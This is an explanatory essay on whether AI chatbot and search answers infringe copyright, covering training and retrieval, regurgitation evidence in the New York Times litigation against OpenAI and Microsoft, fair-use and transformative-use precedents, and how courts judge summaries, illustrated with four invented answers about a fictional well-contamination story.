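# Judging whether an AI answer replaces its sources or makes something new from them

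## How AI answers draw on sources, and what copyright law asks

Chatbots and AI search tools answer questions with text based mostly on what other people wrote, including reporters, encyclopedia editors and forum users. An answer may repeat a source's sentences, paraphrase its findings, or compare it with other sources and criticize it. Publishers complain that readers who get the answer no longer need the original page. AI companies reply that nobody owns facts and that an answer in new words is something new. Each side is clearly right about some answers.

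US copyright law protects expression, meaning an author's wording, selection and arrangement, but leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. Copying protected expression without permission may still be defended as fair use, and courts favour that defence when the use is transformative, meaning it adds something new with a further purpose or a different character rather than replacing the original. Researchers measure related things, such as how many words an answer shares with a source, whether the source supports the answer's claims, and whether people still visit the source. None of these measures is a legal test, though some come close to one.

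### Training and retrieval

A source can reach an AI answer by two routes, the older of which is training. *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), an opinion of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes the process, taking its facts from the publishers' complaints. The developer collects text from the web, stores it and encodes it as numbers. It then feeds the model part of an article and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal values that fix its behaviour, so that the model predicts the article's next word more accurately. Repeating this over billions of texts produces a program that answers a question by predicting which words are likely to come next. The program doesn't consult the article when it answers, and what it retains from the article is mostly general patterns of language and fact.

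AI answers copy their sources' wording mostly because a model sometimes memorizes a passage and repeats it verbatim or nearly so, which people in the field call regurgitation. The best counts come from OpenAI, a defendant in the publishers' lawsuit. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim repeats. That total makes repeats look rarer because it includes conversations unrelated to news, such as those about recipes. In a better test from the same brief, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced no repeats in more than 68,000 outputs. The publishers' experts tried to force repeats with over 250 million prompts, some of them to models the public cannot use. By OpenAI's account, they got partial repeats from fewer than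 2.6 percent of the articles, and those repeats averaged under 4.4 percent of each article's text.

OpenAI also runs a filter that blocks regurgitation, so recent logs might understate what the models would do without it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter. The trade site PPC Land reports a total of 68 alleged repeats in 108 million conversations across the two sides' opening expert reports, which is consistent with the 20 million plus the 88 million. Regurgitation of news still looks rare, but all these counts look only for copied wording and would miss a close paraphrase.

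The other route is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks things up when the question arrives and writes a grounded answer from the pages it finds. OpenAI calls its version Browse. Put together, OpenAI's brief and PPC Land's summary of it give this sequence:

1. The system turns the question into a search query and adds context. "When does MoMA open today" becomes a query with the city and the date in it.
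2. It sends the query to a search engine (Microsoft's Bing, in the version the brief describes), which returns links and short snippets.
3. The model decides from the results which pages might be relevant.
4. The system requests those pages from the publishers' websites.
5. It picks out a limited excerpt from each page. The user never sees the excerpts.
6. The model combines facts from several excerpts into an answer with links to the pages. A limit applies to how many words from any one source can appear.

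This is a defendant's account of how its product is meant to work. The publishers allege that the answers contain "extensive paraphrases and direct quotes" and leave readers no need to visit the site. OpenAI says that more than 96 percent of the Browse copies the publishers complain about went no further than step 2, meaning that Bing returned a snippet but no one requested the page from the publisher's site.

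The important difference for judging an answer is whether the model has the source text as it writes. A model that retrieves an article has its text and a page to link to, while a model working from training alone has neither. Retrieval therefore makes it easy both to link to the article and to paraphrase it closely.

### The order of the legal questions

Under the test the court applied in its 2025 opinion, a copyright owner who sues must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's protected expression. Substantial similarity roughly means that an ordinary reader, looking only at the parts copyright covers, would conclude that one came from the other. If the owner fails to prove either point, the case ends and the court does not consider fair use.

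If the owner proves both, the defendant can argue fair use. The publishers stress that the burden of proving it then lies with the defendant. Courts weigh four factors together:

- **Purpose and character of the use:** what the copier uses the work for, including whether the use is commercial. Whether a use is transformative belongs here.
- **Nature of the work:** a published factual report gets less protection than a novel.
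- **Amount and substantiality:** how much the copier took, measured against the whole work.
- **Effect on the market:** whether the use hurts the market for the work or its value, which is the home of market harm.

An AI system uses an article in at least two ways, though people often treat them as one. It makes internal copies, such as the training dataset, the fetched page and the excerpt, and it shows text to a user. The questions of similarity and fair use apply to each separately. The internal copy is often the entire article, so the parties spend little time on similarity and turn quickly to fair use. The text shown to the user may contain no protected expression, in which case the dispute ends without reaching fair use.

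OpenAI relies on this separation. Its brief treats whether a particular output is too similar to an article as a separate infringement question from training. The US government filed in support of OpenAI and, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation*, also wants courts to judge internal training copies apart from public outputs. This approach helps a defendant because one infringing answer would not then count against the whole model. But the separation can also work against an AI company. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief in support of neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation concluded that training was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not.

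A court that sets out to judge only the internal copy still cannot fully separate it from the output. In the *Google Books* case of 2015, which OpenAI cites throughout, a federal appeals court let Google scan whole books to make them searchable. On the third fair use factor, the amount used, the court focused on how much text the scanning made available to the public, rather than how much Google had copied.

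### One article and four answers

It helps to hold the source fixed and vary the answer. Take an invented newspaper investigation of 800 words, the test article, about contaminated wells in a small town. It opens:

> Ruth Calloway keeps her kettle on the porch now, because boiling her water only made it worse. The water runs clear and smells of nothing, but it carries four times the nitrate allowed in a public supply. The Courier tested 31 private wells in Pell Creek this spring, and 19 of them failed. The county has known since the summer of 2019. It filed the first bad result under correspondence and told nobody, and the town drank contaminated water for seven years.

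Now suppose that people ask AI systems about the water in Pell Creek and get four different answers.

Output A repeats 240 words of the article verbatim, which is 30 percent of it. It begins:

> Ruth Calloway keeps the kettle on the porch now, like a dog that bit someone. The water in her kitchen runs clear, smells of nothing and carries four times the nitrate allowed in a public supply.

This could happen because the model memorized the article or because a retrieval system passed along what it had just fetched.

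Output B is a 200-word paraphrase. It makes ten claims, all of them in the article, and never shares a run of more than six words with it. It does keep the article's order, its framing and its two striking images, the kettle and the drain:

> Ruth Calloway of Pell Creek now leaves her kettle outside. Her tap water looks and smells normal, but it contains four times the nitrate permitted in public supplies, and boiling it raises the concentration. The local paper sampled 31 private wells, and 19 failed. County officials had known since 2019 and said nothing, so residents kept drinking the water for seven years.

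Output C is short enough to give whole. In 40 words it states three facts, with a link on the last word:

> This spring the Pell Creek Courier found unsafe nitrate in 19 of the 31 Pell Creek wells it sampled. County officials had seen a failing test in 2019 but did not warn residents. The full investigation is here.

Output D runs to 250 words. It compares the article with two other reports, quotes 30 words of it and criticizes its sampling. Of its ten claims, five come from the article, three from the other reports, and two are its own criticism. Part of it reads:

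> The Courier writes: "The county has known since the summer of 2019. It filed the first bad result under correspondence, told nobody, and for seven years the town drank from its own drain." The paper's tests don't support that last clause, because it sampled 31 wells whose owners had volunteered, and people who already distrust their water are the first to volunteer. A state survey of 60 randomly chosen wells found 14 over the limit.

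A and D are the easy cases. A reader of A has a large piece of the story in the reporter's own sentences and not much reason to pay for the rest. A reader of D gets grounds for doubting the Courier that the Courier did not provide, and D quotes the line about the drain to dispute it. Most people would say that A replaces the article and D makes something new from it, and a court would probably agree.

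B is hard to judge because it passes the simple checks. A search for copied text finds almost none, and a fact-checker with the article in hand would pass every claim. Yet the reporter chose to open with a kettle and thought up the drain, and B uses both in the same order, which leaves its reader little reason to open the article. Reasonable people could disagree about how much of that is protected expression and how much is just the facts, told in the order anybody would tell them.

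C takes three facts, and copyright doesn't protect facts, so a court probably wouldn't need to consider fair use. But someone who only wanted to know whether the water was safe now knows, and may never follow the link. The Courier could lose that visit to C, and the loss might still not count under copyright law. In the real litigation against Microsoft and OpenAI, publishers argue that chatbots can replace a visit to the source, and they quote Microsoft's own lead counsel as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" (MLex, *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case*, 2026).

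### The New York Times case

That litigation is the main ongoing test in the United States. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, had sued OpenAI that September, and other publishers followed the Times: the Daily News and seven other local papers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting (which publishes *Mother Jones*) and, in April 2025, the technology publisher Ziff Davis. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a dozen similar cases went that month to a single judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein.

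Stein has already ruled twice on AI answers at an early stage, with different results. In April 2025 he dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over "abridgments", mostly bulleted summaries of its articles, because they were not substantially similar to the originals. Later that year he let book authors go ahead with a claim about ChatGPT's outputs. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that a reasonable jury could find those outputs substantially similar to the books. Output C looks much like the summaries in the claim Stein dismissed. Output B, with its borrowed kettle, falls somewhere between the two rulings.

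On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all moved for summary judgment, a decision without a trial where the important facts are not in real dispute. OpenAI wants a ruling that both training and Browse are fair use. As a fallback for Browse, it argues that the Times in effect gave permission by taking nearly a year to block crawlers with robots.txt, a file websites can use to turn them away.

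Each side answered the other on 23 October. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that training and grounding both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers, and that copyright is not an "opt out" regime. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining, the main stage of training, with web browsing, the separate feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news.

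On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders with an interest in the result. Microsoft was still filing on 23 November, and Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) described the fair use briefing as nearing its end.

Stein had not ruled on the motions by late November. OpenAI's running page on the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, lists the September motions but no decision. When the parties filed, Axios expected him to decide within months whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*). The law professor Matthew Sag, who filed one of the 56 briefs, points out in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the ruling will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.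 It will also be the first in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York, on whether training a language model is fair use.

Stein's ruling may not cover the answers themselves, at least for ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that the publishers' motion makes the claims about grounding and outputs only against Microsoft, because the court has not yet decided a request for sanctions against OpenAI. Stein could therefore decide whether OpenAI may copy articles inside its systems and leave open whether an answer like output B infringes.

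## New purpose: what makes a use transformative

Judge Stein's ruling will depend heavily on the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, and mostly on whether OpenAI's use of news articles is transformative. The copyright statute doesn't contain that word. Judges developed the idea case by case, starting long before computers, and whether a use is transformative now depends on what the copier uses the work for.

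### How judges arrived at the definition

*Folsom v. Marsh* (1841) concerned a biography of George Washington that took 353 of its 866 pages from another editor's collection of Washington's writings. Justice Joseph Story ruled against the biographer. Story wrote that a reviewer may quote a book generously to criticize it, but may not take the most important parts so that people read the review instead. He asked, among other things, how far the copying would "supersede the objects" of the original, meaning serve the original's purpose in its place.

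The Supreme Court built its test on that phrase in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a dispute over a rap parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Court asked whether a new work merely supersedes the objects of the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) quotes this passage. The Court called works that add something in this sense transformative, a term from a 1990 article by the judge Pierre Leval. The parody could qualify because it had to borrow from the song to make fun of it.

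Leval later applied the term himself in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the *Google Books* case. Google had scanned millions of books so that anyone could type in a word, learn which books contained it and see a few short snippets. The libraries that supplied the books could also download the scans. Leval judged the search, the snippets and the library downloads separately and found all three fair. People buy a book to read it but use the search to find out which books might be worth reading. He wrote that a transformative use "communicates something new and different from the original or expands its utility". The phrase "expands its utility" favors technology companies, since a copier can expand a work's utility without changing a word of it.

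*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) made the definition stricter. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later based a series of portraits on one of her pictures. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the portraits, *Orange Prince*, for the cover of a magazine about him. Seven of the nine justices held that Warhol's changes to the picture, and the new meaning critics saw in them, weren't enough to make this use transformative. Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines, and on that cover *Orange Prince* served the same purpose as her photograph.

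The justices in the majority considered only that licence. They did not decide whether Warhol's foundation could hang the same picture in a museum, because the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. They also treated difference in purpose as a matter of degree. When two uses have much the same purpose and the copier's is commercial, the copier needs some other good reason for copying.

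### New words and new machines

People who call AI answers transformative often mean that the wording or the technology is new. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the September brief that describes Browse, opens with the point that the company's systems answer questions "in the model's own words". That is a good reply to a charge of copying protected expression, but it does little to show a new purpose. A film of a novel is almost entirely new content, and the filmmaker still needs the novelist's permission.

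A use can also be transformative without changing the text. ASTM, a standards organization, holds copyright in technical standards that many building codes adopt as law. The website UpCodes republishes those standards word for word. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that this was likely fair use. The court found the use transformative even though UpCodes added no content of its own. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) explains that the judges saw a distinct purpose in telling people "only what the law is".

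A new technology is easier to confuse with a new purpose, because it usually lets people do something they couldn't do before. Whitford (2026), in *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use*, reports that copyright owners now accept that ChatGPT has many novel uses, but argue that an innovative technology can still be a substitute for the works used to train it. When she wrote, on 9 September, no federal court had found the training of a generative model non-transformative.

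### What courts have held about AI

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup called training on their books "transformative—spectacularly so" and likened it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He judged each use separately and did not excuse Anthropic's keeping pirated books as a permanent library.

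In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued over at least 666 copies of their books, which Meta had downloaded from pirate sites to train its Llama models. Judge Chhabria saw "no serious question" that the training was highly transformative. He reasoned that people read the books for entertainment or education, but use language models to edit emails, translate passages, find recipes or get tax advice. Nobody could use Llama to read the books, since Meta's expert couldn't get it to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them, even with prompts designed to force copying.

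A group of law professors argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading one, so the purpose is the same. Chhabria answered that a model learns statistical patterns in how words go together, and that training it gives anyone a tool for writing new things, which teaching a single student does not. The plaintiffs also complained that Llama could imitate their writing, and he replied that copyright doesn't protect style. But he warned that a transformative use can still be unfair if it does enough harm to the market, including by diluting it.

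His comparison suits novels better than newspapers, because people open a newspaper, unlike a spy novel, to find a recipe or look something up. According to Axios, The New York Times makes a related point. It says the California authors lost because they never showed that AI outputs competed with their books, and that its own evidence is different.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* went the other way. Ross Intelligence, now bankrupt, sold a search engine for lawyers. Its much larger competitor was Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion, and link each one to the passage behind it. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, sets out what Ross did with them:

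1. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant.
2. The drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
3. Ross trained its program on the memos, so that it learned which passages answer which questions.
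4. A lawyer who typed in a question got back passages from public judicial opinions. The program wrote nothing new, and it didn't show users the headnotes.

In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left fair use to a jury. Knowing Machines' *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* records his suggestion that Ross might win if its use was transformative intermediate copying, meaning copying done to make a product that doesn't contain the copies. Bibas changed his mind in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (2025) and ruled for Thomson Reuters. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, he found that Ross's use had no further purpose or different character because Ross had meant to build a competitor to Westlaw.

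Ross got some credit for not showing users the headnotes, but only under the third factor, the amount used, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the finding on purpose puzzling because the tool's output did not repeat the headnotes. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* adds that Bibas distinguished older cases about intermediate copies of software but did not discuss *Google Books*, where the copying also served a search tool. That is a serious gap, though filling it might not have saved Ross, since Google wasn't selling books in competition with the authors whose books it scanned.

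Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025) reports that on appeal Ross called its use "spectacularly transformative", echoing Alsup. The Third Circuit disagreed on 29 September 2026, in an opinion quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI* (2026). Montgomery-Reeves wrote that using the headnotes for training was an "intermediate step" that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But Ross took that step to benefit its legal research platform, so the use was "minimally transformative at best".

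Rights holders and their critics both read the decision as reaching beyond Ross. Kevin Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The judges stressed that Ross's program was not generative, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expect parties in the pending generative cases to test the reasoning almost at once. Stein sits in a different circuit and doesn't have to follow the ruling.

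In the table, "new" means new compared with the work that the defendant copied.

| Case | New content? | New technology? | New purpose, in the court's view? | Transformative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Campbell* (1994) | Yes | No | Yes, mocking the song | Yes |
| *Google Books* (2015) | No | Yes | Yes, finding books | Yes |
| *Warhol* (2023) | Yes | No | No, both illustrate stories about Prince | Not enough |
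| *Bartz* and *Kadrey* (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, building a general tool | Highly |
| *UpCodes* (2026) | No | Partly | Yes, stating the law | Yes, at an early stage |
| *Ross* (2026) | No | Yes | No, legal research | Minimally at best |

The last column follows the purpose column in every row, while new content and new technology each appear on both sides. This pattern is less helpful than it looks because the court has some freedom in how it describes the purpose.

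### The government's position

The United States filed its statement of interest on 1 September 2026, four weeks before the *Ross* appeal ruling. It supports OpenAI on training partly because it wants a strong American AI industry, for national security among other reasons. Its lawyers separate training from outputs by relying on *Warhol* and *Google Books*, which judge each use on its own. A newspaper uses language to entertain or educate readers directly, while OpenAI copies articles into a training set so that a model can learn patterns of vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. The Department of Justice calls this a difference in kind.

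Its closest precedent is *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court let Google copy another company's code exactly so that programmers could use familiar commands on a new smartphone platform. The lawyers also cite Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. If training and later output were a single use, they say, she would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. The comparison doesn't prove much, because Didion couldn't write for a billion people at once. Chhabria had already rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren for much the same reason.

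The government's support covers only training. Its lawyers accept that an output may not be transformative if the model reconstructs an original work and distributes it. They don't discuss Browse, but they note in a footnote that publishers can sell developers access to real-time and paywalled material however the training question is decided. That access is close to what a grounded answer needs.

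Ross brought the statement to the Third Circuit's attention, and Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't support Ross's defence (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). Applied in full, the government's approach should have helped Ross a good deal, because training Ross's program revealed no headnotes to anyone. But the judges focused on the product Ross was building rather than on the training. The two positions can still fit together, because a general model has thousands of uses, most of them unrelated to any one training text, while Ross's program had one use, the same as Westlaw's. That distinction raises the question of whether Browse is more like a general model or Ross's program.

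### OpenAI's argument for Browse

OpenAI defends Browse separately from training. Its argument on purpose has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Browse fetches articles only to extract facts, which copyright doesn't protect.
2. Users never see the copies that it fetches.
3. Browse is an interactive research tool, whereas newspapers report the news and try to engage readers.
4. Browse therefore uses the articles for a different purpose, and the use is transformative.

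**Extracting facts.** Good precedent supports copying a protected work to get at the unprotected material inside it. OpenAI cites *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), about a company that wanted property data held in a copyrighted database program. The appeals court said the company could copy protected material if that was the only way to extract the data. But the program's owner sold software, and tax assessors had gathered the data. A newspaper gathers the facts itself, and they are much of what its customers pay for. Gathering facts doesn't give the newspaper copyright in them, though, so OpenAI is right about the law here.

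Whether Browse takes *only* facts depends on its answers. Its limit on the words from any one source would stop output A but not output B, which takes the kettle and the drain without the sentences.

**Copies that nobody sees.** OpenAI's description of the fetched page and the excerpt makes it technically plausible that nobody sees the copies. How much that helps legally depends on the court. Hiding the headnotes gave Ross almost no help on the question of purpose. In New York, OpenAI can point to *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which Leval listed reasons that can justify copying. One is that the copier renders a valuable service to the public "without allowing public access to the copy". Decisions of Leval's appeals court do bind Stein. But the service must be one that the original doesn't already provide, or at least different enough to justify the copying, so keeping the copies hidden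 isn't enough on its own.

**Research and reporting.** The sides disagree here because publishers see grounding as news delivery. A person who asks what happened in Pell Creek wants what a newspaper exists to supply, and the answer provides it. Microsoft describes its Copilot assistant as letting users have a "conversation with the internet about what it knows". Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, responds in *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it* (2026) that the internet doesn't know anything, but reporters and editors do.

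OpenAI's own examples both support and weaken its argument that ChatGPT is a research tool. Its lawyers describe a user who has ChatGPT go through fifty sources on hurricanes or headphones and return a synthesis with links. No single newspaper article does that, and "research tool" is a fair name for it. They also mention telling users that the New York Philharmonic has appointed a music director, or that the Dow has reached a new high. Those are news items, and people have always read newspapers to get them. In 2013, a judge in the same New York court rejected a similar research-tool argument from the news-monitoring service Meltwater.

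Under *Warhol*, courts look at the specific use, and people use Browse in many ways. The publishers therefore go too far in treating every grounded answer as news delivery, as does OpenAI in treating every one as research. OpenAI has the better case when a question needs several sources, and the publishers do when one article answers it.

Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would need one more step, because the copy and the answer are separate uses. For training, the government can say that the copy's purpose is to build a general tool and that no particular answer defines it. Browse copies an article to answer one question about what the article covers, so it is hard to say what the copy is for without mentioning that answer. If the answer serves the article's purpose, then under the reasoning in *Ross* the copy would too. The answer may still be lawful because it takes only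 facts, which would help OpenAI a lot on market harm but wouldn't make the copy's purpose new.

### How generally to describe a purpose

Whether a use seems transformative depends largely on how broadly its purpose is described. In the *Ross* appeal, Thomson Reuters described the shared purpose broadly, as helping researchers find relevant law, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026). The use looks new under a narrower description, in which headnotes summarize points of law for lawyers and Ross's memos taught a program to match questions with passages. Sterne Kessler report that Ross conceded at oral argument that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, and then struggled to explain why that didn't matter.

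Five months before it ruled against Ross, the same appeals court accepted a narrow description of the use's purpose in *UpCodes*. Described broadly, UpCodes and ASTM both give builders the text of technical standards. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, saw the April ruling as a possible path to victory for AI companies but doubted that it would transfer easily. Evidence of competition may explain the difference between the two cases. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched, whereas ASTM failed to show that UpCodes was taking its market. If so, courts are partly weighing market harm, the fourth factor, when they decide the first, and they are likely to describe the purpose broadly when a defendant plainly wants the original's customers.

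The four answers about Pell Creek show how much the choice can change a verdict. The rows below describe the article and the answers in terms that go from broad to narrow.

| Description of purpose | A (verbatim) | B (close paraphrase) | C (three facts and a link) | D (comparison and criticism) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inform people about the world | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The article reports what the Courier found in the wells; does the answer? | Same | Same | Same | Partly different |
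| The article addresses the public; the answer responds to one person's question | Different | Different | Different | Different |

The broad row would make almost no nonfiction transformative, not even a hostile review. The narrow row would make a verbatim copy transformative because a chatbot delivered it on request, and a photocopying service would qualify for the same reason. A judge needs a description between the two, and the middle row is reasonable because it describes what readers come to the Courier for.

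Under the middle description, A clearly fails because only its technology is new. D does best because it quotes in order to criticize, like the reviewer Story described in 1841. The statute also lists criticism and comment among its examples of fair purposes. But five of D's ten claims only report what the article found, so a judge could call D's quotation transformative without saying the same of every sentence around it.

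Whether an answer is transformative can also depend on the question. If someone asks whether the water is safe and gets C, the answer has the same purpose as the article, which is to report the Courier's findings. If someone asks which newspapers have investigated the wells and gets the same 40 words, C works more like Google's book search, pointing the reader towards something to read. C is probably lawful either way. An answer can be legal without being transformative, and on Chhabria's account a transformative use can still be unfair.

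B is non-transformative in every row except one, and in that row A would count as transformative too. The person who asked got a shorter version of the Courier story, though OpenAI could call the exchange that produced B interactive research. If B copies any protected expression, the first factor will probably count against it.

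## Facts and expression: when a summary copies

Deciding whether a summary took any protected expression is often harder than deciding whether the use was fair. A summary is meant to convey what its source reports, so a judge has to separate the facts in a news story from the author's way of presenting them.

### Setting the facts aside

All the recent rulings on AI summaries come from New York. The federal appeals court there set out the method in a 1999 case about news abstracts, which Go Syfert's *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Bus. Data, Inc*, a page on a case-law site, reproduces in full. An ordinary reader's overall impression is a poor guide to copying in journalism, because two accurate reports of a council meeting will look alike even if neither reporter has read the other. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, judges therefore apply a "more discerning" test:

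1. They check that the defendant actually worked from the source. With a grounded answer this is seldom in doubt, since the system fetched the page.
2. They set aside whatever copyright doesn't cover, such as events, figures and ideas.
3. They look at the remainder: what the author chose to include, in what order, with what emphasis and in what words.
4. They ask whether the second work took enough of that remainder, in amount and in importance.

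Step 3 covers more than wording. In 1977, the same court ruled against a publication that had summarized a brokerage's research reports and credited the brokerage. It held that copyright covers both an author's words and "the way he structures his material and marshals facts". A summary can therefore infringe without repeating a sentence. Step 2 helps the summarizer at least as much as step 3 hurts, because the facts it removes are most of what people read the news for.

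### Comline's abstracts

Comline did by hand roughly what an AI news summarizer does. Its editors picked out newspaper articles, abstractors put them into English, and rewriters gave them a common style, which took about 36 minutes per article. In 1997 it published about 17,000 abstracts, a third of them from the Japanese business publisher Nikkei, which sued Comline over 22 abstracts.

Comline said it had copied only facts. Judge John Walker and two colleagues compared the texts for themselves and decided that 20 of the 22 abstracts infringed. These followed the Nikkei articles sentence by sentence, occasionally merging two sentences or splitting one, and on average they used about two-thirds of the protected material. They infringed even though they were translations and the English words were Comline's own.

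The other two did not infringe, for different reasons. Exhibit 12E gave nearly every fact in its article, but in a different order and in sentences Comline wrote itself, so it took no expression. Exhibit 21E translated the first paragraph of a six-paragraph article, about 20 percent of the whole, and avoided infringement only because the copied portion was short. Walker thought it "a close call". He declined to set a rule that 20 percent is safe, because the amount that matters depends on the kind of work. A mostly factual article has less in it to protect, so a copier has to take more of it to infringe.

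The trial judge had also faulted Comline's abstracts for taking the crucial facts of each story. Walker rejected that reasoning because a crucial fact gets no more protection than a minor one. A publisher therefore can't win by showing that a chatbot repeated the facts of its scoop.

Comline also argued that 20 abstracts were trivial beside the 90,000 articles Nikkei publishes each year. The court rejected this because each article has its own copyright protection. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's low counts of regurgitation don't excuse an answer that repeats an article.

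### A guide to *Twin Peaks*

A judge has far fewer facts to set aside in fiction, because the author made up the events too. In 1990 a publisher released a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*, and 46 pages of it retold the plots of the first eight episodes. A typical line reads, "Cooper speculates that the white powder is cocaine, but Harry can't believe it." In *Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd*, Judge Newman (1993) held for the same appeals court that the guide infringed.

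The publisher admitted taking 89 lines of dialogue, which was enough to decide the point. Newman also found "comprehensive nonliteral similarity", because every plot twist appeared in the same order as in the scripts. The trial judge hadn't relied on that similarity, so the court didn't strictly need this finding, but it is the one that matters for a paraphrase.

A summarizer had a better defence in the nineteenth century. In *Folsom v. Marsh*, the Washington biography case, Story wrote that a "fair and bona fide abridgment" was not piracy if the abridger had put real work into condensing the original. Newman explained that this is no longer the law. Under the current statute, an abridgment is a derivative work, which only the copyright owner may make or license, so skill in condensing isn't a defence in itself.

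Very thin summaries are still fairly safe. In 1911 a New York court declined to stop a book of opera stories that gave only a "vague, fragmentary and superficial idea of the plot". Newman also allowed for critics who describe a plot briefly to comment on it.

### Three rulings from 2025

The federal trial court in Manhattan ruled on AI summaries three times in 2025. Judge Stein ruled twice and Judge Colleen McMahon once. Each time, the AI company had asked the judge to dismiss a claim on the pleadings, before any trial of the facts. Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025), from the related Ziff Davis suit, explains that at this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and may not choose between two plausible inferences from them.

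A judge who dismisses a claim has decided that the plaintiff would lose even on its own version of events. That is a much firmer conclusion than letting the claim continue, which means only that the plaintiff might win.

| | *New York Times v. Microsoft* (April) | Authors' case against OpenAI (October) | *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | *Mother Jones* articles | George R.R. Martin's novels | News and magazine articles |
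| Outputs | Bullet points and short paragraphs | A plot summary and an outline for a sequel | Verbatim copies, and summaries mixing copied text with close paraphrase |
| Judge's view | Not similar, as a matter of law | A jury could find them similar | Publishers plausibly allege similarity |
| Result | Stein dismissed the claim | The claim continues | The claim continues |

The April ruling concerned summaries by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, reports that Stein reviewed about a dozen pages of them and found that they differed from the articles in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure". Stein relied on *Nihon Keizai*. Like Exhibit 12E, the summaries arranged the facts differently and used different sentences.

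It isn't clear how much those summaries copied. Advance Local Media's *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a brief in the Cohere case, argues that the *Mother Jones* complaint showed no verbatim copying or close paraphrasing. But Diab, a law professor, found lengthy verbatim extracts in two of the summaries. Diab's account is probably safer to rely on, because the publishers had a reason to make the April outputs look as different from Cohere's as possible. If Diab is right, a summary can contain some copied text and still pass.

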